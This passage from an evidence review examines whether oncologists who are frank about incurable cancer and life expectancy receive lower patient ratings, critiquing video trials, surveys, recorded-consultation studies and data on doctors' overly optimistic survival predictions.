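Patients' ratings of their doctors could also influence their beliefs about treatment. A patient who admires her oncologist may conclude that treatment from such a good doctor must have a chance of working. Worsening illness could also lower both optimism and ratings, since a patient whose cancer has grown during chemotherapy has reason to be more realistic and less pleased with her care. The researchers adjusted for physical functioning, which should capture some of this, but they had to estimate it statistically for the 22% of patients with missing data.

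The researchers' own account also presents a difficulty, because they note that several studies have found that oncologists usually do tell patients when a cancer is not curable. If so, many patients at both ends of the rating scale heard the same fact, and their physicians differed at most in how long they dwelt on it. In one ethnographic study that Weeks and colleagues cite, doctor and patient both moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment options and schedule, and this focus on treatment led to false optimism. A patient who leaves such a consultation with dates, drug names and a list of side effects may well rate it highly, even though the physician spent little time on the prognosis.

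Weeks and colleagues gave another reason to think that physicians shape patients' beliefs. Among colorectal cancer patients, 72% of those treated in integrated health networks gave inaccurate answers, compared with 85% of those treated elsewhere. The researchers suggested that providers may improve patients' understanding if they see doing so as part of their job. But the lung cancer figures were 69% and 70%, so the advantage appeared in only one of the two cancers. The figures also measure what patients believe rather than how they rate their physicians.

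On the survey alone, then, a candour penalty is a reasonable guess and no more. A video-vignette study can test it more directly.

### Two physicians, equally kind, with different messages

Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed two videos of about four minutes each to 100 patients with advanced cancer at a supportive care clinic in the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The cancer was metastatic in 74 of them. In both videos, an actor playing a physician talked to the same actress, who played a patient with advanced cancer. The patient she played had been through several lines of chemotherapy, was in poor physical condition and was not a good candidate for more chemotherapy.

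In the less optimistic video, the physician told the patient explicitly that there were no further treatment options. In the more optimistic one, he added vague remarks about possible future treatments. Each script contained five empathetic statements. The researchers filmed two actors of similar age and appearance in both scripts, so that a more likeable actor could not skew the results. They then watched the films without sound to compare posture and expression, and listened without pictures to compare the voices.

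The study randomized which message each patient saw first and which actor delivered it. After each video, the patient rated the physician on five scales, such as warm to cold and caring to uncaring. Total scores could range from 0 (most compassionate) to 50 (least compassionate).

| Median compassion score (0 is best) | More optimistic | Less optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| First video only | 19 | 26 |
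| Second video only | 10 | 17 |
| Both videos pooled | 15 | 23 |

The first row was the researchers' main test and is the cleanest comparison. Fifty patients had seen only the optimistic physician and 50 only the frank one, so neither group could compare the two. The optimistic physician still scored seven points better on average (p = 0.009), a moderate gap of about half a standard deviation. Individual scores overlapped a good deal, with the middle half of patients giving the optimistic physician between 9 and 27 and the frank one between 14 and 34.

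The pooled figures in the paper's abstract use both ratings from every patient. They show a similar gap of eight points, with more statistical certainty because each patient serves as her own comparison. But patients rated the second video with the first in mind, and in ordinary life people seldom watch two oncologists deliver different news to the same person. The order of viewing also made the pooled scores better for both physicians.

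Patients preferred whichever physician they saw second. Across both messages, the median score (lower is better) was 23 for the first physician and 14 for the second. Coming second improved a physician's score by about nine points, slightly more than being optimistic did. A frank physician seen second (17) did a little better than an optimistic one seen first (19). The order effect can't have created the gap between the messages, because equal numbers of patients saw each message first. Tanco and colleagues had seen the same effect in two earlier trials, and they suggest that people may need to hear a hard conversation more than once before they can accept it. They treat the order effect as preliminary because some other video studies have not found one.

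Of the patients, 57 preferred the optimistic physician, 22 preferred the frank one and 21 had no preference. The order of the videos made a significant difference here too. Patients were also more likely to call the optimistic physician trustworthy (63 patients against 39) and able (73 against 50). They therefore rated the frank physician lower on competence as well as warmth.

Before watching the videos, the patients had shown no significant preference between an optimistic and a realistic message. Tanco and colleagues also cite a British survey of 220 cancer outpatients, who considered the content of bad news more important than how supportively it was delivered. If that is typical, we would not expect five kind sentences to offset an unwelcome message.

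The trial also has some bearing on the rival explanations of the 2012 survey. Patients who came in with more trust in the medical profession gave better compassion scores whichever message they heard, so trust could raise survey ratings regardless of what the physician does. Hopefulness, which the team measured with a standard questionnaire, had no significant association with the scores. This is weak evidence against the idea that hopeful people rate everyone highly, though a trial of 100 patients could have missed a modest effect.

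It is less clear how far the result applies to real clinics. The patients were judging a stranger after four minutes, and Tanco and colleagues point out that someone with a long and trusting relationship with her oncologist may react differently. Patients earlier in their illness may also react differently, since those in the study had already received bad news several times. The ratings in the 2012 survey covered months of care and more than warmth, so a frank physician might score lower on warmth but higher on information. But a slightly lower score on a single question would be enough to move a physician out of that survey's top band.

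Other video experiments, which tested different wording, have not found a penalty at all.

### Whether the optimistic message was true

The optimistic physician in the videos offered nothing more specific than the possibility of further treatment if the patient's physical condition improved. He did not promise a cure, a particular drug or extra time.

Surbone (2015) discussed truthfulness in *Truthfulness of More Optimistic vs Less Optimistic Messages for Patients*, a comment in the journal that published the trial. Truthfulness affects what we can say the trial tested. A physician who tells a frail patient that they could reconsider chemotherapy if she gets stronger may be stating a fact, since oncologists withhold treatment from people too weak for it. But if he thinks she will almost certainly not get stronger, he has misled her without saying anything false.

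An actor reading a script has no belief about the patient, so the experiment leaves open whether the optimistic physician was candid. If he was inflating her chances, viewers rewarded him for a lack of candour. If he sincerely thought she might recover enough for more treatment, both physicians were candid but made different forecasts, and viewers liked the one with better news. The team fairly clearly favours the first reading, because in their account of a later trial they call the more optimistic physician "inappropriately optimistic".

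Viewers had only each physician's words and manner to go on, and nothing in the videos showed which one had judged the case correctly. The trust ratings are therefore the most troubling part of the result, since far more patients called the hopeful physician trustworthy. On this evidence, asking patients whether a physician is trustworthy will not identify the one who is telling the truth.

The scripts also differed in more than hopefulness, because one physician explicitly ruled out further treatment while the other vaguely left it open. Patients may have disliked the finality more than the honesty. A third script, in which the physician said plainly that no treatment would help and then explained what the clinic would do for the patient instead, could have helped show which they disliked. Tanco and colleagues seem to have had something similar in mind when they called for research on how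 to structure less optimistic messages.

Both scripts concern the end of treatment, whereas patients in the 2012 survey were within months of diagnosis. For them, candour would have meant hearing that chemotherapy could help but not cure. That is milder news than hearing that nothing more can be done, so delivering it may lower a physician's ratings less.

Oncology Nursing News' *Delivering Bad News* called the trial's results unsurprising but raised the concern that physicians might frame information so hopefully that patients would expect too much of treatment. In *Communication of Bad News to Patients*, a clinician who had regarded honesty as the most respectful approach wrote that the trial "gave me pause". If many physicians respond like that, believing that candour lowers ratings could make them less frank, even if the effect in real consultations is small.

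### What happens when the patient then gets worse

In 2017 Tanco, Azhar and colleagues reported a second trial, in *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*, which tested whether patients would lower their ratings of a hopeful physician once events proved him wrong. They randomly assigned 128 patients with advanced cancer to watch a video of either a more optimistic or a less optimistic physician. The patients rated the physician, learned from a short account that the patient in the video had got worse, and rated him again.

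Learning how things turned out hardly changed viewers' compassion scores, and did not lead them to conclude that the hopeful physician had been less kind. On the 50-point scale, the average change was 1.7 points in the optimistic group and 0.89 in the other. The p-values printed next to these changes, 0.47 and 0.12, look as if they have been swapped, but neither change is statistically significant in either order.

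Viewers' other ratings fell for both physicians. Scores for overall impression fell by 0.79 points in the optimistic group and 1.17 in the less optimistic group, a difference that could easily be due to chance if the groups were about equal in size. Ratings of professionalism fell by 0.88 and 0.76, respectively. Viewers seem to have marked both doctors down for the bad outcome itself, even though the less optimistic one had given an accurate warning.

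Optimism itself lowered ratings on only one measure. Patients who had watched the optimistic physician became less willing to choose him for themselves or a family member. The fall was small, an average of 0.29 points per question, but this is arguably the most practical of the judgements, and Tanco and colleagues singled it out in their conclusions.

These results compare each group's ratings before and after the news, so they do not show how far apart the two physicians ended up. But because compassion scores barely changed in either group, any lead the optimistic physician had at the start would have largely survived. Learning the outcome did little, if anything, to make patients revise their opinion of the physician who had misjudged it.

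The effect is probably even weaker outside the laboratory. The researchers told every viewer about the decline straight after the video, while the physician's words were fresh in their minds. Real patients typically find out over months, and by then they may have forgotten what the physician said. In the 2012 survey, many patients gave their ratings before they could have known how their treatment would end.

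### Disliking the bearer of bad news

A general tendency to dislike people who bring bad news would explain why a frank physician gets lower ratings than a less frank one who is just as kind. John, Blunden and Liu (2019) report eleven experiments on this tendency in *Shooting the Messenger*, mostly about events unrelated to the messenger's choices. In the first, another person told participants the result of a random draw. Participants liked the messenger less when the result was bad, although the messenger plainly had no control over it.

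In further experiments, participants disliked the person who delivered bad news but not a bystander. This dislike was also distinct from the irritation of hearing something one disagrees with. That distinction matters in oncology, where a hopeful patient might dislike a frank physician merely because she thinks he is wrong.

John and colleagues think that people are trying to make sense of chance. Bad news prompts them to look for a reason, and the messenger is the nearest person to whom they can attach one. They tested this account in several steps:

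- Receiving bad news increased participants' desire to make sense of what had happened.
- When the researchers stimulated that desire directly, participants disliked the messenger more.
- Dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected.
- Participants who disliked the messenger more also tended to believe that he or she had bad motives.

Cancer fits this account fairly well, since patients often ask why it happened to them and medicine rarely has a satisfying answer. An honest prognosis will most surprise the patients whose misunderstanding is most hopeful. If the experimental result on unexpected news carries over to cancer care, a physician risks losing the most goodwill with the patients who most need correcting, and the risk is greater if a previous doctor has been vague.

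The match with the Houston trials is imperfect, however. People watching the videos were not receiving news about themselves, and Tanco and colleagues had told them so. They may have identified with the patient anyway, as nearly half had already had more than two types of chemotherapy. A simpler possible explanation is that viewers thought it kind to offer a sick person some hope and gave the physician credit for it. Unlike a mere messenger, an oncologist also chose the treatment that has stopped working, so a patient who blames him for the result is less irrational than someone who blames the person announcing a lottery number.

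Real consultations provide modest evidence for the same conclusion. In *The influence of "bad news" and "neutral/good news" on patients' perception*, Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024) found that cancer patients who had received bad news rated their physicians' empathy significantly lower than those who had received neutral or good news, but the effect was small. The bad-news consultations lasted 11 minutes longer on average, so lack of time was not the reason. The researchers thought that patients might be projecting the news onto the physician, or that physicians might be concentrating on the message and paying less attention to the patient.

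If the second possibility were true, patients would be noticing a real lapse and the lower rating would be fair. Tanco and colleagues ruled this out in their videos by giving both physicians the same manner and the same number of empathetic statements, and the gap remained. But the study of real appointments compared patients who received different news, and a physician with bad news might have been rated lower even after softening it. That study therefore supports a penalty for giving bad news, which is not quite the same as a penalty for being candid about it.

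Tanco and colleagues list fear of blame and fear of destroying hope among the reasons doctors avoid conversations about prognosis. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* describes doctors who often play down how serious the news is because they fear the patient will lose hope and become depressed. It connects this with a wider reluctance to pass on unpleasant messages, which psychologists call the MUM effect, for "minimizing unpleasant message".

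The last two experiments by John and colleagues suggest that a physician can reduce the penalty. The researchers varied what participants knew about the messenger's motives, separately from whether the news was good or bad. Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew that he or she meant well. The patients in Houston saw a stranger for four minutes, but a patient who has seen the same oncologist for a year usually has good reason to believe that the oncologist means well.

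## The case that candour leaves the relationship intact

The penalty for candour mostly disappears when researchers study patients with their own oncologists instead of showing patients an actor. These studies make a large penalty in ordinary practice unlikely, but they do not prove that candour is harmless, because most are observational and the randomized trials changed the amount of frank talk only slightly.

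### What patients recall being told about life expectancy

The US study Coping With Cancer enrolled patients between 2002 and 2008 and followed them until death. All had metastatic cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy, and all had a relative or friend who helped care for them. In 2015 Enzinger and colleagues published an analysis of 590 of these patients. Interviewers had asked them whether their doctors had discussed how long they had left to live, and whether they would want to be told if their doctor knew.

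Although 71% of patients wanted an estimate, only 17.6% (104 patients) recalled receiving one. More than half of the whole group (326 patients) wanted an estimate but did not recall getting one. Of the 104 patients who recalled an estimate, 93 wanted one.

| | Recalled an estimate | Did not recall one |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to estimate their own life expectancy | 66% | 47% |
| Median self-estimate | 12 months | 48 months |
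| Self-estimate wrong by more than five years | 9.5% | 35.5% |
| Described themselves as terminally ill | 61% | 29% |
| Median actual survival | 4.8 months | 5.8 months |
| Strong relationship with their physician | 71% | 68% |

Median survival was 5.4 months overall, so both groups were far too hopeful, but the patients who recalled an estimate were much more accurate. They had typically heard "six months" and expected twelve. After adjustment for age, race, religiousness and physical condition, their own estimates were 17.2 months shorter than those of the other patients (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 28.2). *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, found that disclosure was associated with more accurate understanding in all five studies that compared the two, though two of those studies shared some patients.

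The researchers asked patients whether they trusted their physician, respected him or her, felt comfortable asking questions, felt respected, and felt that the physician saw them as a whole person. A relationship counted as strong only if the patient said yes to all five. Patients who recalled an estimate had slightly higher odds of a strong relationship (adjusted odds ratio 1.20, 0.75 to 1.93).

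That interval is fairly wide. If 68% of patients have a strong relationship without disclosure, the interval corresponds to anything from about 61% to 80% with disclosure, so a modest drop remains possible. A drop as large as the halved odds implied by Weeks and colleagues' survey looks less likely, because an odds ratio of about 0.5 falls well outside the interval. The two studies measured different things, so this comparison is rough.

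The study found no clear harm to mood, but it was too small to rule out a real increase in depression. Before adjustment, patients who recalled an estimate were sadder, scoring 6.73 on a ten-point scale against 5.11 for the rest. Adjusting for age, cancer type, physical condition and other factors narrowed the gap to 5.50 against 4.87, which is compatible with chance. Worry did not differ significantly before or after adjustment. Major depression affected 10% of the patients who recalled an estimate (only ten people) and 5.5% of the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.85, with an interval from 0.83 to 4.14.

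How long patients expected to live was also associated with their plans for the end of life. Those with a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt to restart the heart, expected to live a median of 13 months, while those without one expected 60. Patients who preferred life-prolonging care expected 60 months, and the others expected 24. The adjusted ratios were 0.44 for having the order and 1.49 for preferring life-prolonging care. The paper describes these as the change for each extra year of expected life, but the researchers had converted the estimates to logarithms with base 12. One unit on that scale is a twelvefold increase, such as from one month to twelve, so the change for a single extra year is usually much smaller, though in the same direction. A patient may also shorten her estimate after discussing a resuscitation order, so it is uncertain which came first.

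The study's biggest weakness is that it relied on what patients remembered. About 37% of the patients recalled discussing their wishes for end-of-life care, twice as many as recalled an estimate of survival. Some doctors probably discussed the end of life without saying when it might come, and some patients probably forgot or shut out what they heard. If the patients who took the news worst were also the most likely to forget it, the study would wrongly count any damage to their relationships with their doctors among patients who had not been given an estimate.

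The measure of the relationship can also miss small changes. A patient who finds her oncologist a little colder after a frank conversation can still say that she trusts and respects him. Enzinger and colleagues concluded that relationships do not seem to suffer "irreparable damage", which does not rule out smaller or temporary damage.

### Recorded consultations and later ratings

Recordings show what was said in a visit without relying on the patient's memory. Fenton, Duberstein and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Prognostic Discussions on the Patient-Physician Relationship*, analysed recorded visits by 265 patients with advanced cancer to 38 oncologists in western New York and Sacramento. The patients were in the VOICE trial, in which most of those who disagreed with their oncologist about survival did not know they disagreed.

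For each visit, coders counted statements and questions about prognosis, from either side, in nine areas such as whether the cancer was curable and whether to move to palliative treatment. Each statement added about 1.6 points, up to five points per area, so the scale ran from 0 to 45. The average visit scored 4.1, which is only two or three statements, and the highest scored 19.2.

Patients rated their oncologist before the visit, two to seven days after it, and again about three months after it. The main measure was the 16-item Human Connection scale, which measures how much patients like, trust and respect their physician and is scored from 16 to 64. A second scale measured how confident patients were of getting the information and attention they needed.

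Neither rating fell when visits included more talk about prognosis. Visits with about five more statements about prognosis than average were associated with a gain of 1.43 points on the Human Connection scale after three months (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 2.72). In the first week, the gain was 0.82 points, which was compatible with no change. Scores on the second scale hardly changed at either time.

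Fenton and colleagues suggest that talking about prognosis may even strengthen the relationship. The evidence for that is thin, because the gain was small and reached statistical significance in only one of the four main comparisons. There is better evidence that these conversations do not weaken the relationship. The researchers also asked patients after three months whether they had discussed their life expectancy with their oncologist, and the 79 of 216 who said yes had not lowered their ratings either.

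This design avoids several problems of the 2012 survey because patients rated one named oncologist before and after a visit that the researchers recorded. A patient who gives everyone high marks would do so both times, so her generosity would have little effect on the difference between her two ratings.

However, the coders counted how much people said about prognosis without judging whether it was realistic. An oncologist who talked at length about how well the next drug might work could have scored as high as one who said plainly that the disease was incurable. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of the conversations may have been too superficial to upset anyone. Frank conversations may leave relationships intact, but the study provides only limited evidence about them because most visits contained so little talk about prognosis.

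The three-month results also leave out 45 patients who had died, for whom the conversation was probably hardest. Nearly all of them would have answered in the first week, when ratings showed no decline, so their later absence cannot explain the whole result.

### Training oncologists and coaching patients

The VOICE trial was designed to change consultations. Epstein, Duberstein and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a Patient-Centered Communication Intervention on Oncologist-Patient Communication, Quality of Life*, randomly assigned 19 oncologists to training and 19 to none. The trained oncologists' 130 patients in the trial received coaching, and the other oncologists' 135 did not.

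The oncologists trained in their own offices, in two sessions totalling an hour and three-quarters. They watched a short video and then practised with actors playing patients with advanced cancer, who told them how they had come across. The actors also commented on up to two recordings of each oncologist's real visits. One technique was "ask-tell-ask", in which the physician asks what the patient wants to know, tells her, then asks what she has understood. *A Joanna Briggs Institute Framework Approach to Shared Decision Making in End‐of‐Life* lists the materials, which included a reminder card for oncologists and a booklet for patients.

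Each coached patient met a coach for an hour before a visit, along with a relative or friend if one was taking part. They went through a list of possible questions and picked the ones that mattered most to the patient. The coach then made up to three follow-up phone calls. Coaches encouraged patients to raise prognosis at the recorded visit only if the patients had made it a priority.

The researchers then compared recordings of the first visit after coaching with recordings from the control group. They combined four measures into one score for the quality of communication, and it rose by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. In a typical visit this meant:

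- 5.7 more statements in which patients took an active part or oncologists encouraged them to (up 44%);
- 0.6 more supportive responses to emotion (up 71%);
- 1.4 more statements about prognosis and treatment choices (up 38%).

Only the first of these was statistically significant on its own.

Training barely changed shared understanding. Patients and oncologists disagreed about two-year survival in 59% of pairs with training and 62% without it, and about curability in 39% and 44%, respectively. None of the three scales measuring the relationship differed significantly between the groups, and neither did quality of life or the use of aggressive treatment near death.

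Although VOICE assigned oncologists at random, it is not a decisive test of whether candour harms relationships, because the oncologists did not become much more candid. A change of 1.4 statements per visit, which could have been due to chance, was unlikely to shift ratings in either direction. The trial is more informative about assertive patients. Epstein and colleagues had reason to expect that patients who ask more questions would judge their doctors more harshly, but these patients did ask more and gave similar ratings.

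Two other trials support the same conclusion, with similar limits. In *Effect of the Serious Illness Care Program in Outpatient Oncology*, Bernacki, Paladino and Neville (2019) tested a programme in 278 patients with advanced cancer to improve conversations about values and goals. Patients' sense of alliance with their clinicians, a secondary outcome, did not differ between the groups. Fenton and colleagues describe a trial in which end-of-life communication training, mostly for junior doctors, did not change patients' ratings of communication but increased the patients' depressive symptoms. A conversation may therefore harm patients even if their ratings stay the same.

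More personal approaches may do better at changing what patients understand. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, a systematic review, singles out larger trials in which staff checked whether each patient was ready for prognostic information before giving it. Staff kept checking and corrected misunderstandings as they arose, and accurate understanding increased and lasted longer. VOICE offered patients one coaching session and some phone calls. Those patients lived a median of 16 months, so its effects may have worn off.

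### Parents of children with cancer

Studies of parents provide a similar test in families who usually want a lot of information. Mack, Wolfe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication About Prognosis Between Parents and Physicians of Children With Cancer*, surveyed 194 parents in Boston one month to a year after their child's diagnosis. Jane Weeks, who led the 2012 survey of patients' expectations, was a co-author.

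Of these parents, 87% wanted as much detail about prognosis as possible, and 85% thought it very or extremely important to have it in numbers. Among the 36% who found the information very or extremely upsetting, 49% wished they had more, compared with 29% of the other parents. Only one parent in the survey wished for less.

Physicians who hold back when a parent looks distressed may therefore misread what the parent wants. Upset parents were also more likely to report that the oncologist had never discussed prognosis, but very few parents reported this and the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 5.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 31.36).

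One result is harder to reconcile with the case for candour. Parents who found the information upsetting were less likely to trust the oncologist's judgement completely (odds ratio 0.40) and less likely to say that the oncologist always conveyed information sensitively (0.38). The link with sensitivity remained after adjustment for the child's chances. Mack and colleagues suggest that insensitive delivery may have made the news more upsetting. But parents distressed by the news may also judge the person who gave it to be insensitive, as we would expect from the experiments on disliking messengers. Parents answered all the questions at the same time, so the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

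The same parents also answered questions about hope. In *Hope and prognostic disclosure*, Mack, Wolfe and colleagues counted how many elements of prognosis each parent had heard from the physician. After adjustment, each additional element was associated with 1.60 times the odds that the parent always felt hopeful after talking to the physician. High-quality communication had a much stronger association, with an odds ratio of 6.58. The association with disclosure held even when the child had less than a 25% chance of cure.

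A later survey by Marron and colleagues covered 353 parents at two children's hospitals. The ASCO Post reported that parents who received more prognostic information were not significantly more anxious, more depressed or less hopeful. Among parents whose child had less than a 75% chance of cure, those who rated the oncologist's communication style highly had 2.45 times the odds of trusting the oncologist. Neither good communication nor disclosure was associated with a significantly more accurate understanding of the child's chances. The parents' trust seems to have depended on how the oncologist talked to them, regardless of whether they understood the prognosis accurately.

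That finding matters for judging physicians by their ratings. It is good news that a physician can be frank and keep a family's trust, but a family may also trust a physician whose message they did not take in.

These results carry over only partly to adults with incurable cancer. In the Boston survey, physicians gave 59% of the children at least a 75% chance of cure, so disclosure was often good news. Because parents make decisions for someone else, they may want facts they would avoid if they were the patient. Both surveys also relied on parents' own accounts of what they had heard.

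Families differ in what they want to know, and asking them would help. But *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists* (2025) notes that paediatric oncologists seldom ask before a difficult conversation.

### Explicit wording and a promise to stay

In some video experiments, viewers have favoured the franker physician. In 2013 van Vliet and colleagues in the Netherlands filmed four versions of a consultation in which an oncologist told a woman that her breast cancer could no longer be cured. The oncologist either talked explicitly about how long the patient might live or stayed general, and either did or did not reassure her that the team would go on looking after her whatever happened. About a hundred women watched, roughly half of them breast cancer survivors and the rest healthy.

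Explicit information and reassurance each made viewers feel less uncertain and more satisfied, and viewers responded best to the version that combined the two. The explicit version did not make them more anxious.

In another Dutch experiment in 2014, Sep and colleagues showed healthy women a bad-news consultation with or without this kind of reassurance. The women who heard the reassurance calmed down more, as measured by skin conductance, and remembered more of what the oncologist had said. This suggests a practical reason to combine frankness with support, since a patient in shock may take in little after hearing the word "incurable".

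In 2019, Mori and colleagues reported a similar test in Japan, where doctors have traditionally been more reluctant to tell patients that their prognosis is poor. About a hundred women who had undergone surgery for breast cancer watched more and less explicit versions of a consultation about an incurable recurrence. After the more explicit version, they were slightly less uncertain, slightly more satisfied and no more anxious. The differences were small, so the main lesson is that being explicit did the physician no harm.

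In all of these experiments, the viewers imagined themselves in the patient's place. None had just learned that she was dying, and a healthy woman may value clear information more than she would if she were the patient. The viewers in the Houston trials, who did have advanced cancer, preferred the more hopeful physician.

*Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects through clinicians' nocebo information* describes a newer video experiment about advanced breast cancer. Some versions of the script again included reassurance of continuing support, this time combined with an explanation of how expecting side effects can help to cause them (the "nocebo" effect). The researchers did not vary how frank the oncologist was about survival, so the experiment cannot show whether support makes up for bad news.

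In interviews about real conversations, patients also distinguish being told the truth from being told it badly. *Discussing prognosis and the end of life with patients with advanced cancer* reports that patients were generally pleased with their conversations and found them easier with a doctor they had known a long time. One woman with chronic lung disease described a doctor who walked in and, still holding the doorknob, told her that her situation "really sucks". He was probably right, but she was deeply hurt.

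### Giving the best, typical and worst cases

Physicians can also give a range instead of a single number. Suppose an oncologist believes median survival for people in a patient's situation is 12 months. "You have about a year" is easy to remember, but many such patients will die much sooner or live much longer.

In 2011 Kiely and colleagues worked out a simple alternative from trials of chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer. A physician can multiply the median survival by a quarter, a half, two and three to estimate the range roughly. For a median of 12 months, this gives 3, 6, 24 and 36 months.

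| Scenario | Calculation | Survival | Patients out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 12 × ¼ | 3 months or less | about 10 |
| Typical | 12 × ½ to 12 × 2 | 6 months to 2 years | about 50 |
| Best case | 12 × 3 | 3 years or more | about 10 |

The remaining 30 or so fall into the gaps, about 15 between three and six months and 15 between two and three years.

The multiples make sense if we assume that the risk of dying stays the same from month to month. Half of the patients still alive then die in each 12-month period, so the share alive after t months is 2^(−t/12). That is 84% at 3 months, 71% at 6 months, 25% at 2 years and 12.5% at 3 years. The rule of thumb gives 90%, 75%, 25% and 10%, which is close enough for a conversation.

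An oncologist using the method would tell the patient that, of 100 people like her, about 10 would die within three months, about half would live between six months and two years, and about 10 would live three years or more. This leaves room for hope without exaggerating her chances, because some patients do live that long. It also gives her a reason to put her affairs in order soon.

The estimate is candid only if the patient hears all three parts. A physician who dwells on the best case can mislead her with a true statement, and even a patient who hears all three parts may remember only the last. The range also does not indicate whether the cancer can be cured. A woman who hears "three years or more" may take it to mean "perhaps for good" unless the physician tells her separately that treatment will not eliminate the cancer.

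There is less evidence on how the method affects patients' view of their physician. The VOICE trial encouraged oncologists to present both sides of an estimate, and coders counted each use of best and worst cases. But trained oncologists did not clearly do this more often than the others, so the trial can't show whether patients would have liked it.

### Why some studies find a penalty and others do not

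Much of the conflict between the video experiments probably arises because they compared frankness with different messages. In Houston, the frank physician ruled out further treatment while the hopeful one left it open. In the Dutch and Japanese experiments, both physicians gave bad news, but one was clearer about it. Viewers may well prefer clear bad news to vague bad news and still prefer to hear that there is something left to try.

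The studies of real clinics made a different comparison. Coping With Cancer compared patients who recalled an estimate with patients who did not, whatever else they had been told. Some of the second group may have had an evasive oncologist, and evasion has drawbacks too, since most patients want to know. Patients could therefore rate a frank physician no lower than a silent one, but still lower than one who holds out false hope.

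Selection may also skew studies of patients who have been told their prognosis. Derry, Reid and Prigerson (2019), in *Advanced cancer patients’ understanding of prognostic information*, suggest that clinicians may share less with distressed patients, who may be afraid to ask. If physicians mostly tell the people who can bear it, studies of those people will make disclosure look safer than it would be for everyone. A video experiment avoids this by assigning the message at random.

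This selection is partly appropriate for the question of candour, though, because nine in ten of the patients who recalled an estimate in Coping With Cancer wanted to know their prognosis. Their experience is a reasonable guide to what happens when a physician answers a patient who asks, but it offers little evidence about forcing a prognosis on patients who don't want one.

The measures differ as well. Before their recorded visits, patients in VOICE already gave their oncologists an average of 58 out of 64 on the Human Connection scale, so scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Ratings of trust in a familiar doctor may be harder to change than ratings of a stranger's warmth, which in Houston were near the middle of the scale. A slight cooling in the relationship could also be too small to show up in answers to a question about trust, yet still keep a physician from getting a perfect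 score in the 2012 survey.

Timing may matter too. The Houston viewers gave their ratings right after the video, when the disappointment was fresh. The earliest follow-up in the study by Fenton and colleagues came two days after the visit. By then a patient could have talked to her family and perhaps decided that her oncologist was right to tell her. She also knew her oncologist, whereas the Houston viewers were judging a stranger.

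Finally, the 2012 survey linked ratings to what patients believed, while the clinic studies linked them to what patients were told. Patients' beliefs can differ from what they were told, because many remain hopeful after a frank conversation and some guess the truth without one. If hopeful patients rate every physician highly, optimistic beliefs would go with higher ratings in the survey, while disclosure would make no difference to ratings in the clinic studies. Both findings would then be correct, and neither would show that honesty lowers a physician's ratings.

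## Whether physicians themselves are too optimistic

A physician may sincerely expect a patient to live longer than she will. If the patient believes that estimate, she misunderstands her prognosis, and more candour from the physician would not correct her. The argument over candour and ratings leaves out this possibility, because it is based on the assumption that physicians know how ill their patients are and then decide how much to say.

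### Predictions at hospice referral

The best-known evidence that doctors are too hopeful comes from a Chicago study, *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000). The researchers telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to one of five hospice programmes and asked for their best estimate of how long the patient would live. They collected estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients. The doctors were speaking to researchers rather than patients, so they had little reason to sound more hopeful than they were.

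The patients lived for a median of 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if the actual survival was within about a third of the predicted survival. For a patient who lived 24 days, any prediction from 18 to 36 days would count as accurate. By this standard, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Under a looser standard, which accepted predictions from half to double the actual survival, only 34% were accurate and 55% were still too optimistic.

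People often quote another figure from the study, that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3 on average. It appeared in a UChicago Medicine press release, *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000). The researchers divided each patient's predicted survival by their actual survival, then averaged the 468 ratios. These ratios have no upper limit, so patients who die within days can dominate the mean.

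Suppose a doctor predicts 60 days for each of five patients, who live 3, 30, 60, 60 and 120 days. The ratios of predicted to actual survival are 20, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, and their mean is 4.9. But the doctor predicted 300 days in total and the patients lived 273, so the predictions were about 10% too high overall. Without the patient who died after three days, the mean ratio falls to 1.1.

The Chicago data have the same feature.

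| Actual survival | Patients | Mean of predicted ÷ actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 days | 251 | 7.95 |
| 31–90 days | 130 | 2.88 |
| 91–180 days | 49 | 1.36 |
| Over 180 days | 38 | 0.71 |

Christakis and Lamont label these figures (795%, 288% and so on) as percentage overestimates, but they average out to the reported 5.3 only if they are predicted survival as a percentage of actual survival. If so, doctors underestimated survival for patients who lived longer than six months. Sorting patients by how long they lived exaggerates the trend, because the ones who died first are bound to include those whose deaths most surprised their doctors.

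*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives the doctors' median prediction as 77 days, about 3.2 times the median survival. Medians are less sensitive to a handful of very early deaths, so "roughly threefold" is a fairer summary than "fivefold", but the error is still large. Nearly half of the patients (46%) died at least a month before the predicted date, and only 13% died at least a month after it.

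### Which doctors made the errors

Only about 17% of the doctors in the Chicago study were oncologists. A third were general internists, and the rest included family doctors, geriatricians, surgeons and other specialists. A third of the patients did not have cancer. The study's main figures describe doctors who refer people to hospices, so they do not by themselves show that oncologists are too optimistic.

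In the paper's results by specialty, 24 of the 105 predictions by oncologists were accurate and 10 were too pessimistic, which leaves 71 (68%) that were too optimistic. Oncologists therefore predicted no better than their colleagues at this stage of illness. But across all the specialties, 67% of predictions for cancer patients were too optimistic, so the oncologists' errors may have had more to do with their patients than with their own outlook.

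Doctors who had known the patient longer were less accurate. Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors who are less personally invested in the outcome may predict better, and they recommend second opinions, particularly from experienced colleagues. Doctors in the most experienced quarter had 63% lower odds of an optimistic error and 78% lower odds of a pessimistic one.

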